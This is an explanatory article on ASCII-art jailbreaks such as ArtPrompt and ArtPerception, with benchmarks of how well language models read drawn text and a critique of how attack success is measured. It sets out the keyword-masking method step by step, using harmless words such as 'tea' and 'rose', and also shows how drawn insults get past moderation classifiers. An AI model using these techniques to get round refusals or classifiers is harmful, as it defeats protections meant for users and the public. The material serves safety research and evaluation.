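# ASCII-art rendering of sensitive keywords to bypass language model refusals

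## Background: drawn words, tokens and refusals

ASCII art is a picture or word made by arranging printed characters in rows. The name comes from the American Standard Code for Information Interchange, a 1963 standard for encoding text, which has 95 printable characters. The term is also used loosely for any picture made of text. People have drawn this way for well over a century. In 2024 researchers began publishing work on using ASCII art to get around the safeguards of language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A person can read a drawn word at a glance, but the model receives only the characters that form it.

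Here is the word TEA:

```
#####  #####   ###
  #    #      #   #
  #    ####   #####
  #    #      #   #
  #    #####  #   #
```

The number signs are the fill characters, the small characters that make up each large letter. People can still read TEA if zeros or the letters of another word replace the number signs. A font is a fixed set of patterns, one for each letter. ASCII-art fonts vary as much as printed ones. Some are blocky, some are slanted, and some are only outlines.

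*Read Over the Lines* (Berezin, Farahbakhsh and Crespi, 2024) traces ASCII art to the late nineteenth century and mentions the typewriter pictures that Flora Stacey made in 1898. Magazines of the mid-twentieth century printed typewriter puzzles, lists of keystrokes that produced a picture when typed. Early computer printers often could not print graphics, so operators marked the start of each print job with a sheet of huge letters made of characters. From the late 1970s ASCII art spread through bulletin board systems, computers that people dialled into to exchange messages and files. Automatic generators followed, such as FIGlet, a free program first released in 1991 that prints any word in a font the user chooses.

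ASCII-art generators matter most here because they removed the need to draw words by hand. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2024), who introduced the ArtPrompt jailbreak, took 234 fonts from a free software library, and Berezin and colleagues took 269 from the same library. An attacker can render a word in any of these fonts with one line of code.

### Tokens, refusals and filters

A program called a tokenizer cuts text into tokens, chunks that are often several characters long. A language model receives the tokens as one sequence rather than as a page. In the drawing above, the number sign that starts the stem of the T is directly below the middle of the bar, but in the sequence it comes nineteen characters later, after the tops of the E and the A. This is roughly why shapes are hard to recognize from tokens.

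Developers give a model its general abilities through pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. Safety training then teaches the model to refuse harmful requests. Jiang and colleagues list the usual methods: supervised fine-tuning, where the model learns from sample answers; reinforcement learning from human feedback, where people's preferences between answers steer the training; and red-teaming, where testers look for harmful requests that the model fails to refuse. They argue that these methods all deal with what words mean in ordinary running text, so they don't cover a word that exists only in the layout.

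A refusal is a response in which a model declines to carry out a request. A jailbreak is an input that gets the model to do what its safety training taught it to refuse. Jailbreaks range from role-play to encodings, and their effectiveness varies more than their reputation suggests. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) put 264 hazardous requests to eight models with downloadable weights, first plainly and then rewritten with known techniques. Across the eleven techniques they analysed, the share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% to 18.65%. Three of the larger models gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than without it. Maple and colleagues leave open the possibility that this happened because these models failed to interpret the rewritten requests. In any test with drawn words, too, a model may look safe only because it cannot read the drawing.

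A moderation classifier is a separate system that labels messages as acceptable or harmful but does not write answers. A forum can use one without a chatbot, and a company can use one to screen a chatbot's incoming requests or its replies. A drawn keyword in a request may therefore have to get past a classifier as well as the model's own tendency to refuse.

### Two opposite uses

Suppose a model refused to talk about tea. Someone could ask "How long should I steep a cup of tea?" with the word "tea" replaced by a drawing of it, and tell the model to work out the word and then answer. ArtPrompt is built on this technique, called keyword masking, which removes the word likely to cause a refusal and supplies it in another form. The attacker needs the model to recover the word and act on it, so the answer is useless if the model reads TEA as TEN. The words "steep" and "cup" also narrow the possibilities,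 and Jiang and colleagues count on the surrounding sentence to help the model identify the missing word.

The other use is to get insults past a classifier, and it involves no request to a model. Somebody posts a drawn insult under a video, where people can read it but the classifier receives rows of punctuation. Berezin and colleagues built a benchmark, ToxASCII, to test how often this works. *Text Speaks Louder than Vision* (Wang, Hooi and colleagues, 2025) describes examples from online comments: skulls made of stars and hearts, and hostile words whose fill characters spell "love" or "joy". Here the poster needs the classifier to misread the word, because a classifier that recovered it could flag it like any other insult.

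Models that read ASCII art better should therefore miss fewer drawn insults. The effect on masked requests is harder to predict, because a model that recovers the hidden word could either act on the request or recognise that it should refuse.

Several other disguises are easy to confuse with ASCII art. Look-alike letters, such as a Cyrillic "а" in place of a Latin "a", change which characters spell the word but leave it at normal size on its line. A cipher replaces letters by a rule, such as moving each one place along the alphabet so that TEA becomes UFB, and people have to decode it too. Invisible Unicode characters placed between the letters change the model's input without changing how the text looks on the screen.

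### What counts as success

The non-refusal rate is the share of attempts that the model does not refuse, whether or not its answer is harmful. Researchers often compute it by searching each answer for stock refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry". The attack success rate is the share of attempts that meet a study's own rule for success, and those rules differ a great deal. The judge is the person, list of phrases or other model that applies the rule.

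Suppose ten people send the tea question, with the word "tea" drawn in ASCII art, to the model that is supposed to refuse it. The lenient judge accepts any relevant information about tea, while the strict judge accepts only a complete, specific answer, so their counts can differ widely.

| What the model does | Answers | Not refused | Success, lenient judge | Success, strict judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
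| Declines | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Misreads the word and answers about something else | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Only repeats the question | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Makes vague remarks about tea | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Gives the steeping time and how to adjust it | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 10 | 9 | 4 | 1 |

The non-refusal rate is 90%, and the attack success rate is 40% or 10%, depending on what counts as success. All three figures are correct, but they measure different things. The gaps between them are probably wider for drawn words than for plainly worded attacks, because a model that misreads the drawing often has no harmful request to refuse.

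Real data contain gaps at least this wide between non-refusal and success. In 2024, Jiang and colleagues tested 50 harmful requests and had GPT-4 rate the harm in each answer from 1 to 5, counting only a 5 as success. DeepInception, a jailbreak that wraps the request in nested fictional scenes, had a non-refusal rate of 100% against GPT-4 but a success rate of zero, with an average harm score of 1.30.

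In the same 2024 tests, a method that appends a computer-searched string of characters had a success rate of 54% against GPT-3.5 but a non-refusal rate of only 30%. If both rates describe the same answers, many of them must have contained a stock refusal phrase along with the harmful content, so phrase matching can also count harmful answers as refusals.

Translation is a closer parallel to drawn words, since it also gives the model something to decode. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) translated requests into languages with little training data, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic, and tested two 2023 models, Llama 2 and Vicuna, and the newer Qwen3. A check for refusal phrases counted 144 of 150 cases (96.0%) as successes, while a stricter judge that also looked at content counted 4 (2.7%). Nguyen and colleagues reviewed 50 of Vicuna's answers and found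 that 31 only translated the request back into English, apparently because the model treated decoding as the whole task.

The stricter judge followed a scoring scheme from Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*. It asks whether the answer is a refusal, then how specific and how convincing it is, with the last two rescaled to run from 0 to 1:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

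"Refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, so a refusal always scores zero. A wholly vague and unconvincing answer also scores zero, while one with 0.5 for specificity and 1 for convincingness scores 0.75. Souly and colleagues compared several judges with human ratings of 1,361 answers from models of 2024 and earlier. On a scale from 0 to 1, phrase matching overstated success by 0.484 on average, while their own scheme was off by 0.012. They also found that jailbreaks which get past safety training tend to make the model less capable, so some answers that appear to comply are of poor quality.

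Moderation classifiers have a different fault as judges. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, points out that harmful wording is different from fulfilling a request: a toxic rant can leave the question unanswered, and a dangerous answer can be polite. Language models make better judges, but their accuracy depends on how they are set up. Mu tested a judge that gives one overall verdict on 330 unrefused answers from GPT-4o mini, a 2024 model. Of the answers this judge passed, human labellers had marked about 35% as failures. A judge that splits the request into sub-questions and grades each one agreed with the human labels 95.2% of the time.

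Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give the arithmetic behind such distortions. Let α be the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly passes. For one attempt per request, the expected result is

expected attack success rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

If an attack's true success rate is 10%, a judge that catches 90% of successes and wrongly counts 30% of failures as successes will report a rate of 36% on average. Most of the successes it reports will actually be failures. The same judge may also make more mistakes on one attack's answers than on another's, so using the same judge for two attacks does not by itself make their reported rates comparable.

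The number of attempts also affects the reported success rate, because many studies count a request as successful if any of several tries works. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a published comparison in which one method had 392 tries per request and the other had one. A request that succeeds 1% of the time has about a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 independent tries. With ASCII art, each additional font can serve as another try. If each drawing had an independent 10% chance of success, using six fonts would raise the rate to 47%, even though no single drawing worked any better.

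For insults addressed to people, Berezin and colleagues instead used attack success rate to measure how often a system failed to recognise a drawn phrase as toxic. They chose phrases that every model in their test labelled as toxic in plain spelling. The test has no answers to grade, so vague or mistaken ones are not a problem. A rate of 100% means that every drawn insult went unnoticed, but it does not show whether a model would carry out a request with the same word drawn in it.

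## How well language models read words and pictures made of characters

### From a grid to a sequence of tokens

Here is the letter H on a grid of five rows and five columns, with dots marking the empty cells:

```
#...#
#...#
#####
#...#
#...#
```

A computer stores this drawing as a single string. With \n standing for each line break, it looks like this:

```
#...#\n#...#\n#####\n#...#\n#...#
```

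Each row takes up six places in the string, five for its cells and one for the line break, so a cell is one place away from the next cell in its row and six places away from the cell directly below it. The left stem of the H is at places 1, 7, 13, 19 and 25, with other cells and line breaks in between.

In a drawing w columns wide, vertical neighbours are w + 1 places apart, so the gap grows with the length of the word. A five-letter word in letters of this size, with two empty columns between letters, is 33 columns wide, so each cell is 34 places before the one below it. The gap can also change from line to line, because people often leave out the spaces at the end of a line. In the earlier drawing of TEA, the first line is one character shorter than the rest, so the step down from it is 19 places and every later step is 20.

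Tokens add another irregularity. A tokenizer merges sequences of characters that are common in ordinary text and code, and it takes no account of columns. Imagine a tokenizer that has single tokens for three dots, for a number sign followed by a line break, and for five number signs followed by a line break. It would cut the H like this:

| Row | Tokens | Position in the sequence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `#` `...` `#\n` | 1, 2, 3 |
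| 2 | `#` `...` `#\n` | 4, 5, 6 |
| 3 | `#####\n` | 7 |
| 4 | `#` `...` `#\n` | 8, 9, 10 |
| 5 | `#` `...` `#` | 11, 12, 13 |

The left stem now falls in tokens 1, 4, 7, 8 and 11, so its rows are three, three, one and three tokens apart, although they are evenly spaced on the page. In the third row, token 7 contains both stems and the crossbar. A model receives each token as an identifying number rather than as a row of characters, so it can place the stems in that row only if it has learned how many number signs token 7 contains. Real tokenizers split the text differently, and changing one letter of a drawn word can change how they split the letters next to it.

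*ASCIIEval* (Jia, Yue and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of ASCII-art pictures, suggests that tokenization is the main bottleneck. In one example, a small drawing of a dog becomes 13 tokens, and arbitrary merges of characters break up its vertical structure. *Perceptual Gaps* (Chong, 2026) gives a similar explanation for a vertical line made of "|" characters. The tokens on each row depend on the neighbouring text, so the model may have trouble recognizing that the characters line up.

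Both explanations are conjectures, and tokenization is unlikely to be the only cause. Chong's models did almost as badly at reading whole strings when they received the drawings as images, which the text tokenizer doesn't process. Models can also recover some kinds of layout from text. In *Learning to Draw ASCII Improves Spatial Reasoning in Language Models* (2026), most of the models answered questions about spatial arrangements more accurately from a text sketch than from a description in words. They were much worse at producing such sketches, with 12–50% accuracy. Perhaps the difficulty is in recognizing a shape formed by many characters that are each meaningless alone.

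### Letters and short strings

Before they built ArtPrompt, Jiang and colleagues measured how well the models of the time read drawn characters. Their benchmark, the Vision-in-Text Challenge, has two parts. One contains 8,424 drawings of single characters, covering 36 digits and letters in 234 fonts. The other contains 8,000 drawings, covering 800 sequences of two to four characters in ten fonts. Four fifths of the sequences have two characters.

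Recognition accuracy is the share of drawings that the model identifies exactly. In these 2024 tests, the best model, a version of GPT-4, identified 25.19% of the single characters and 3.26% of the sequences. GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro and Claude 2 scored between 10% and 14% on single characters and below 0.4% on sequences. Much of the drop occurs because the model must get every character in a sequence right. A model that reads each character correctly 25% of the time, independently, gets two in a row right only about 6% of the time.

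The instructions told the models whether a drawing showed a digit or a letter, so random guessing would have identified about 5.6% of single characters correctly. The smallest Llama 2 model scored 1.01% in 2024, below chance, probably because it often failed to answer in the expected form. Worked examples and requests to reason step by step improved the 2024 results only slightly.

Exact accuracy gives no credit for a near miss, so Jiang and colleagues also calculated a match ratio for each drawing and averaged it over the dataset:

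match ratio = matched characters / characters in the true string

If a drawing shows TEA and the model answers TEN, the match ratio is two thirds, or 67%, while the accuracy is zero.

One version of GPT-3.5 had an odd result on this measure in the 2024 tests. It matched 54.39% of the characters in the sequences, against 19.64% for the most accurate version of GPT-4, but got only 0.01% of whole sequences right. Jiang and colleagues interpret the 54.39% as recognition of about half the characters. This is hard to reconcile with their other results. The same version identified only 10.64% of single characters, and if it had read each character in a sequence correctly 54% of the time, with independent errors, it should have got nearly 30% of the two-character sequences right.

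One possible explanation is that GPT-3.5 gave long answers that happened to contain the right characters. The match ratio doesn't penalize extra characters, so answering TEAPOT for TEA would score 100% on match ratio and zero on accuracy. Whatever the cause, the 54.39% is weak evidence that GPT-3.5 could read drawn letters better than GPT-4.

### What a font and a hint can change

Yang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *ArtPerception*, used longer strings in a harmless recognition test, the first stage of their jailbreak method. They tested four open models from 2024, each with seven to nine billion parameters, on strings drawn in 20 fonts. For every combination of font, orientation and prompting method, they used 200 random strings of capital letters, with 50 each of four, six, eight and ten letters. Because the strings are random, a model can't recognise a few letters and guess the rest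 of the word.

Yang and colleagues scored partial readings by edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one string into another. They divided it by twice the length of the true string and averaged the results:

edit-distance score = edits / (2 × characters in the true string)

If the drawing shows ABCD and the model answers ABXD, one substitution corrects the answer, so the score is 1 / 8 = 0.125. Lower is better. The three recognition metrics treat the same mistakes quite differently:

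| Answer when the drawing shows ABCD | Exact match | Match ratio | Edit-distance score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABCD | Yes | 100% | 0 |
| ABXD | No | 75% | 0.125 |
| ABCDEEEE | No | 100% | 0.5 |
| WXYZ | No | 0% | 0.5 |

The edit-distance score penalises extra characters, but ABCDEEEE scores the same as WXYZ, which has no correct letters. The score is therefore useful mainly for comparing answers of about the right length.

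Accuracy depended heavily on the font. Llama-3-8B, a 2024 model, read 64.5% of the strings correctly in one font and few or none in several others. Mistral-7B, also from 2024, read 16.0% correctly in that font and almost none in many of the others. Yang and colleagues report identical scores for the 2024 models Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2-7B in two fonts, 31.0% in one and 38.0% in the other. This could be a coincidence, but a copying error seems at least as likely.

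The two fonts behind these scores imitate keyboard keys and playing cards. They print each letter as an ordinary character inside a frame, roughly like this:

```
 ___   ___   ___
| T | | E | | A |
|___| |___| |___|
```

A model can pick out T, E and A from the middle line without recognising any shape, so the high scores are poor evidence that it can read letters built from fill characters. The near-zero scores in other fonts are probably a better guide.

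Yang and colleagues also tried giving the model one letter of the string as a hint. In the font where Llama-3-8B, a 2024 model, had read 64.5% of the strings, the best hint raised its accuracy to 73.5%. Hints at two other positions gave 67.0% and 50.5%, the second of which was worse than no hint. Hints helped much more in some settings. For example, one raised the accuracy of Gemma-2-9B, also a 2024 model, to 59.5% in an arrangement where it was typically below 10% without a hint.

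More elaborate prompting did less well. When told to split the drawing into letters and identify them step by step, the same 2024 Llama model fell from 64.5% to 44.5%, and with worked examples it fell to 25.5%. Yang and colleagues conclude that a well-placed hint generally beats both methods in the fonts that the models read best. The comparison isn't quite even, because a hint gives away a quarter of a four-letter string and a tenth of a ten-letter one. But the model still has to get every other letter right, so the gain from a hint at least suggests that a little ordinary text can help it interpret a drawing. The sentence around a masked keyword might help in the same way, though this test didn't include one.

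### Pictures instead of words

ASCIIEval and a later benchmark, ASCIIBench, test whether models can recognise pictures made of characters. A model may recognise a dog from a single detail, such as an ear or a snout, and slightly different drawings can all pass for a dog. Reading the drawn word DOG is a different task because the model has to read each letter, and one mistake can turn the word into another. These benchmarks therefore give only indirect evidence of how well models read hidden keywords, but they cover far more models than the tests with letters.

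ASCIIEval tests models on 3,526 pictures of 359 concepts, nearly all drawn by people. Jia and colleagues removed words from the pictures so that models couldn't read off the answer. For each picture, the model chooses among four options from the same group, such as animals. Three people who each answered 100 questions averaged 98.33%, compared with 25% for guessing.

The results below are accuracies for a selection of models given the pictures as text. Jia and colleagues averaged accuracy over concepts so that common subjects didn't dominate.

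| Model | Released | Accuracy, text input |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2025 | 55.90% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2025 | 50.65% |
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 43.40% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2024 | 35.94% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 2025 | 35.65% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2025 | 31.29% |
| Qwen3-8B | 2025 | 28.28% |

GPT-5 scored highest, with about the score expected of a model that recognised 41% of the pictures and guessed at the rest. By the same calculation, DeepSeek-V3, a 2024 release and the best open model in the test, recognised about 15%, and Qwen3-8B about 4%.

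GPT-5 led DeepSeek-V3 by 19.96 percentage points. The gap between proprietary and open models had widened because OpenAI's and Google's models each improved by more than ten points from 2024 to 2025, while the open families' scores hardly changed. However, Claude Opus 4, also proprietary, scored below several open models. Within a family, larger models generally did better. Gemma 3 scored 27.34% with four billion parameters and 35.65% with 27 billion, which put the larger version ahead of open models many times its size.

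Text-only recognition worked best on small pictures. Jia and colleagues think this is because a small picture often has its distinctive features in a few consecutive characters. A short run of brackets and quotation marks may be enough to suggest a dog's face. In a larger picture, the same features are spread over several lines, so the model has to relate characters that are far apart in the sequence. This pattern fits the tokenization hypothesis, but it could also have other causes, such as large pictures being rarer in the training data.

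Language models also seem to represent the parts of a drawing internally. Tarng, Goel and Kauvar (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, a collection of preliminary results from Anthropic, studied features, patterns of internal activity that correspond to particular concepts. They found that the same feature responds to the eyes of a face in ASCII art, to eyes in prose in several languages, and to eyes in SVG, a code for describing images (quoted in Willison, 2025, *Visual Features Across Modalities*). They found similar features for mouths and ears, and for whole dogs and cats. So a model can connect an arrangement of punctuation with the ordinary concept, at least for some familiar subjects. The features also depend on the rest of the drawing, which suggests that the model does more than match isolated fragments.

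Jia and colleagues then tried to train Qwen3-8B to read pictures made of characters. They used a separate set of 11,836 pictures with multiple-choice questions. This set was noisier than the test set; a person who checked 100 of the pictures scored only 70%. The model's accuracy fell from 28.28% to 26.23% after it was trained to give the right option for each picture. Without this training, it scored 27.21% when allowed to reason before answering.

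Training on explanations worked better. Jia and colleagues gave GPT-5 each picture as both text and an image, and had it explain which parts of the drawing pointed to the answer. They kept the 6,309 explanations that ended in the right answer and trained Qwen3-8B to produce the explanation before its choice. Its accuracy rose by about seven points to 35.66%, level with Gemma 3 27B. Jia and colleagues doubt that the model learned to see in two dimensions. They think it memorised descriptions of small fragments and learned to combine them, which would be less useful for an unfamiliar drawing.

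*ASCIIBench* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 5,135 pictures in 752 classes, again with four options for each picture. With text input, and after the researchers removed answers they could not process, the 2024 models GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini reached 80.26% and 77.27% accuracy averaged over classes. The newer GPT-5-mini reached 61.97%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, scored 57.23%, and the much older GPT-3.5 scored 33.77%.

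Luo and colleagues limited every answer to 50 tokens, so this result is weak evidence that the newer generation reads ASCII art less well. GPT-5-mini normally reasons before it answers, and if its reasoning counted towards the limit, it had almost no room to work out how the lines fitted together. The limit doesn't seem to have cut off the answers themselves, since the model still gave a usable answer in more than 99% of cases. With images, where the model doesn't need to reconstruct the grid, GPT-5-mini had the highest score of all under the same limit.

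Absolute scores also differ between the two benchmarks. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, scored 43.40% on ASCIIEval and 80.26% on ASCIIBench, although both offered four options. Jia and colleagues deliberately used similar concepts as wrong answers in ASCIIEval, which may account for part of the difference, and the two benchmarks use different pictures. Neither score measures how well GPT-4o reads ASCII art in general.

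### Drawn strings in 2026

In a more recent test, Chong examined whether drawn text could serve as a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to tell people from automated programs. Chong used a version of FIGlet to draw 500 random strings of 7 to 15 letters and digits in more than 50 fonts, and asked six models to return each string exactly. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 4 Scout, Qwen3-VL-30B and DeepSeek V3.2 all scored 0% when given the drawings as text.

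Exact accuracy is a harsh measure for strings this long. A model that read each character correctly half the time, with independent errors, would on average get only about one of the 500 strings right. The models that scored zero may therefore still have read some characters correctly.

Chong also measured similarity with a standard Python function, which divides twice the number of characters matched in order by the combined length of the two strings. An answer of ABXD for ABCD has three matches and a combined length of eight, so its similarity is 75%. Gemini 3 Flash averaged 39.38% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 19.17%. The remaining models scored between 12.50% (GPT-5.2) and 16.38%.

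The models with lower scores may not have read the characters at all. Two unrelated random strings of about eleven letters and digits usually share one or two characters in the same order, which gives a similarity of very roughly 10–15%. Only Gemini 3 Flash scored clearly above that level.

Several features of the test made it harder than reading a drawn keyword. The strings were random, so a model could not guess a missing character from the others, as it often could with a word like TEACUP. They were also longer than many ordinary words. They mixed letters with digits, and in many fonts the letter O and the digit zero look nearly alike. Chong has no measurements of how well people did, only an informal impression that they find the drawings easy.

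The test conditions also gave the models little opportunity to work through a drawing. Chong used the default settings and asked for only the string, with no explanation. Five of the six models answered in less than five seconds on average, while DeepSeek took 84 seconds and did no better than most. Chong also gave one simple drawing to ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro with their highest reasoning settings. Both failed, and Gemini got only one character right after more than 145 seconds. One drawing is too little to establish how much reasoning helps, but the result suggests that more time does not reliably solve the problem.

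These results are from models released in 2025, and there are reasons to expect later models to do better. *Reasoning Gym* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025) is a collection of more than 100 programs that generate puzzles and check the answers. One of them draws words in FIGlet fonts, and the model has to identify the word in each drawing. The words have three to seven letters in the easy version and five to ten in the hard one. A developer can use such programs for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a model tries many problems and a program rewards the correct answers. The program can generate a practically unlimited number of new drawings, and no person has to label them.

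The best models that Stojanovski and colleagues tested scored below 50% on the groups of tasks that present visual or spatial problems as text. One of these groups includes reading drawn words, but it also includes tasks such as tracking the colours of a rotating cube, so its average doesn't measure word reading alone. Training on other kinds of problem sometimes improved scores. After training on logic puzzles, Qwen2.5-3B, a small 2024 model, rose from 11.62% to 24.94% on the group that includes word reading. It is unclear how much of this gain came from drawn words.

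Chong, too, expects the weakness to be temporary if websites start using ASCII-art text as a CAPTCHA, because developers would have a reason to train models on it. They would have the same reason if ASCII-art keywords became a common way to attack models.

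## How a drawn keyword is used to get past a refusal

The best model in the 2024 recognition tests read only a quarter of single drawn characters. Jiang and colleagues built ArtPrompt on the idea that a hard-to-read word is less likely to set off a refusal, while the rest of the sentence can still help the model work it out.

### From a sentence to a drawing

Suppose a model refused to talk about roses, and someone wanted to ask it "How do I prune a rose in winter?" The attacker may not know which word causes the refusal, so ArtPrompt hides one word at a time. It skips words such as "how" and "a", which are unlikely to cause a refusal. That leaves three versions of the question:

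| Masked sentence | Some words that would fit |
|---|---|
| How do I ____ a rose in winter? | prune, plant, protect |
| How do I prune a ____ in winter? | rose, vine, hedge |
| How do I prune a rose in ____? | winter, spring, Scotland |

An ASCII-art generator then draws the missing word, and the attacker asks the model to identify the word and answer the question. Only the second version is useful here, because the other two still contain "rose".

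The attacker only needs to be able to send messages to the model, not access its internal workings. There are also few variants to try, since a sentence of N words has at most N versions with one word hidden, while methods that append a computer-searched string have a practically endless number of candidates.

Replacing a word with an ASCII-art drawing is a jailbreak only when the completed sentence is a request that the model should refuse. *Jailbreaks for Black-Box Uncertainty Quantification in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) replaces a randomly chosen word in ordinary text with a drawing, as one way to measure how uncertain a model is about its answers.

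Jiang and colleagues describe ArtPrompt as efficient because it needs one iteration, meaning the attacker can send all the versions at once without waiting for answers. But that can still be a lot of messages, since each candidate word can appear in each font. Yang and colleagues put the maximum at 150 messages for a single harmful instruction.

### The 2024 tests

Jiang and colleagues took their 50 instructions from AdvBench, a public collection of harmful requests, after removing near-duplicates. They tried each attack on GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 2, Gemini Pro and the smallest Llama 2 chat model. GPT-4 scored the responses for harm, and only the top score of 5 counted as success. They set this strict threshold because judging a jailbreak is often subjective, while most models label extreme harm consistently.

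The ArtPrompt paper reports results for two configurations. One uses only the font with the highest success rate, while the other uses several fonts and counts an instruction as a success if any of them works. The second apparently used six fonts, five from a software library and one designed by GPT-4, all chosen because models read them comparatively well.

These are the averages over the five models in the 2024 tests:

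| Method | Non-refusal rate | Mean harm score | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 2% | 1.10 | 1% |
| AutoDAN | 24% | 1.71 | 14% |
| DeepInception | 80% | 2.38 | 22% |
| GCG | 27% | 2.18 | 26% |
| PAIR | 45% | 2.67 | 28% |
| ArtPrompt, one font | 73% | 2.93 | 36% |
| ArtPrompt, several fonts | 84% | 3.60 | 52% |

PAIR, the best competing method, uses a second language model to rewrite the request repeatedly based on the target model's answers. GCG appends a string found by computer search, and AutoDAN evolves readable prompts by selecting and recombining the most effective ones.

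The 2024 tests covered 250 cases, with 50 instructions tried on each of five models. ArtPrompt succeeded in 91 of them with one font, and PAIR succeeded in 70. That lead is real but not huge, and it may be somewhat overstated. If Jiang and colleagues picked the best font by its results on the same 50 instructions, part of its advantage could be luck that wouldn't carry over to new instructions.

The comparison also puts GCG and AutoDAN at a disadvantage, because both need access to a model's internals, which the developers of the four closed models don't provide. Jiang and colleagues therefore attacked the closed models with prompts optimised on other models. On Llama 2, where AutoDAN could work directly on the target, it reached 36% in the 2024 tests, compared with 22% for PAIR and 20% for ArtPrompt with several fonts. DeepInception beat ArtPrompt on Gemini Pro by 78% to 76%, a difference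 of one instruction. ArtPrompt had the best average in 2024 mainly because it worked to some extent on every model, while each rival failed almost completely on at least one.

In ArtPrompt's 2024 single-font tests, about half of the responses that weren't refusals scored below 5, but the published averages don't show how many of those responses misread the drawn word.

### Several fonts mean several tries

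Going from one font to several raised ArtPrompt's average from 36% to 52% in the 2024 tests. Here is an invented example of how extra tries can do this, with five versions of the rose question and three fonts:

| Question | Font A | Font B | Font C | Any font |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Success | Success | – | Success |
| 2 | Success | – | – | Success |
| 3 | – | Success | – | Success |
| 4 | – | – | Success | Success |
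| 5 | – | – | – | – |
| Success rate | 40% | 40% | 20% | 80% |

Only a third of the individual messages succeed, but four of the five questions have at least one success. Adding a font can raise the result in the last column but never lower it.

The gain from trying several fonts depends on how often they succeed on the same instructions. If six fonts each succeeded 36% of the time, independently, at least one would succeed about 93% of the time, far more than the 2024 figure of 52%. The other fonts were presumably weaker than the best one, and some instructions probably failed in every font because the model refused them or could not make sense of them.

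The 36% is closer to the chance that one well-chosen drawing works, while the 52% better describes the risk from an attacker who can keep trying, since the additional fonts worked in 38 cases where the best one had failed. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) also found that the best single setting failed on requests where other settings succeeded in two other attack families, PAIR and one based on invented ciphers. A model trained only against the best ArtPrompt font could remain vulnerable to the others.

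The 52% is less useful for ranking attacks, because the ranking can depend on how many tries each attack gets and how they are arranged. Nguyen and colleagues compared two other methods, DeepInception and one that rewrites the request, on Vicuna, a 2023 model. The rewriting method led 64% to 32% when it could run five separate searches and DeepInception had only one answer. When each method could produce at most five answers and rewriting was limited to one search, DeepInception led 66% to 16%.

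Plain requests can also do much better with repetition. In the same study, Llama 2, a 2023 model, gave no successful answers when it answered 50 plain requests once each. When it answered each request 100 times, the stricter judge found at least one success for half of them. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore recommend comparing any jailbreak that gets many tries with plain requests repeated under random sampling. The 1% for plain requests in the 2024 ArtPrompt tests isn't such a baseline, because Jiang and colleagues had turned random sampling off for the closed models. Repeating the same words would have changed little, while each new font gave those models a different input.

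More tries also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly passes 3% of failed answers and its errors are independent, six failed answers have about a 17% chance of producing at least one false success. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) describes an attack that relies on many samples and had the highest reported success rate, but the lowest rate after correction for such errors.

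Judges also miss successes. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) tested three general language models as judges. They were right 81–94% of the time when they reported a success, but they caught only 6–65% of the real successes. Counting only the top score probably reduces false successes but also misses more real ones, so the 2024 averages for ArtPrompt could be too high or too low.

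### Layout and font

Jiang and colleagues changed one feature of the drawings at a time to see what the attack depended on. In one test they stacked the large letters vertically, like the letters on a hanging shop sign. In another they used fonts that all the models read poorly. The average success rates in these 2024 tests were:

| Drawing | One font | Several fonts |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 36% | 52% |
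| Letters stacked vertically | 20% | 31% |
| Fonts that models read poorly | 24% | 38% |

Weaker fonts reduced the success rate from 52% to 38%, a loss of more than a quarter, though the paper describes it as slight. The vertical layout removed about two fifths of the successes. The paper attributes this to models recognising vertical words less well and becoming unsure what the request is. This explanation seems likely, but it is a conjecture.

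Average non-refusal rates also fell in the 2024 several-font tests, from 84% to 64% with vertical letters and to 74% with weaker fonts. This is surprising, because a model that can't read the forbidden word has less reason to refuse. Some models may have apologised for being unable to identify the word. The phrase-matching rule would count "I'm sorry, I can't read this" as a refusal, even though safety training didn't cause it.

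The weaker fonts still worked 38% of the time in 2024. Those models read these fonts badly even one letter at a time, so they must often have relied on the surrounding sentence. A useful control would be to leave out the drawing and measure how often a model fills the gap correctly. If the success rate stayed about the same, that would suggest the attack works more because the word is missing than because it is drawn in ASCII art.

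### ArtPerception

Yang and colleagues designed ArtPerception to replace ArtPrompt's trial and error with preparation. The attacker first runs the harmless recognition test on random strings to find the font, layout and type of hint that each target model reads best. A second language model, GPT-4o mini, then rates each word of the harmful instruction by how strongly it suggests a violation of OpenAI's usage policies. The attacker replaces the two highest-rated words with drawings and sends the target model a single message.

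If the rules forbade talk of roses, the second model would probably rank "rose" first in the rose question. The attacker would then hide "rose", and perhaps "prune", and send the question once.

ArtPerception sends each harmful request in a single message, but only after testing how well the model recognizes ASCII art. If Yang and colleagues tried every combination of font, layout and prompting method, this test took 48,000 messages per model. An attacker needs to run it only once for each model, and its messages contain nothing harmful for a filter to detect. Still, ArtPerception is efficient only for someone who plans to send many harmful requests to the same model.

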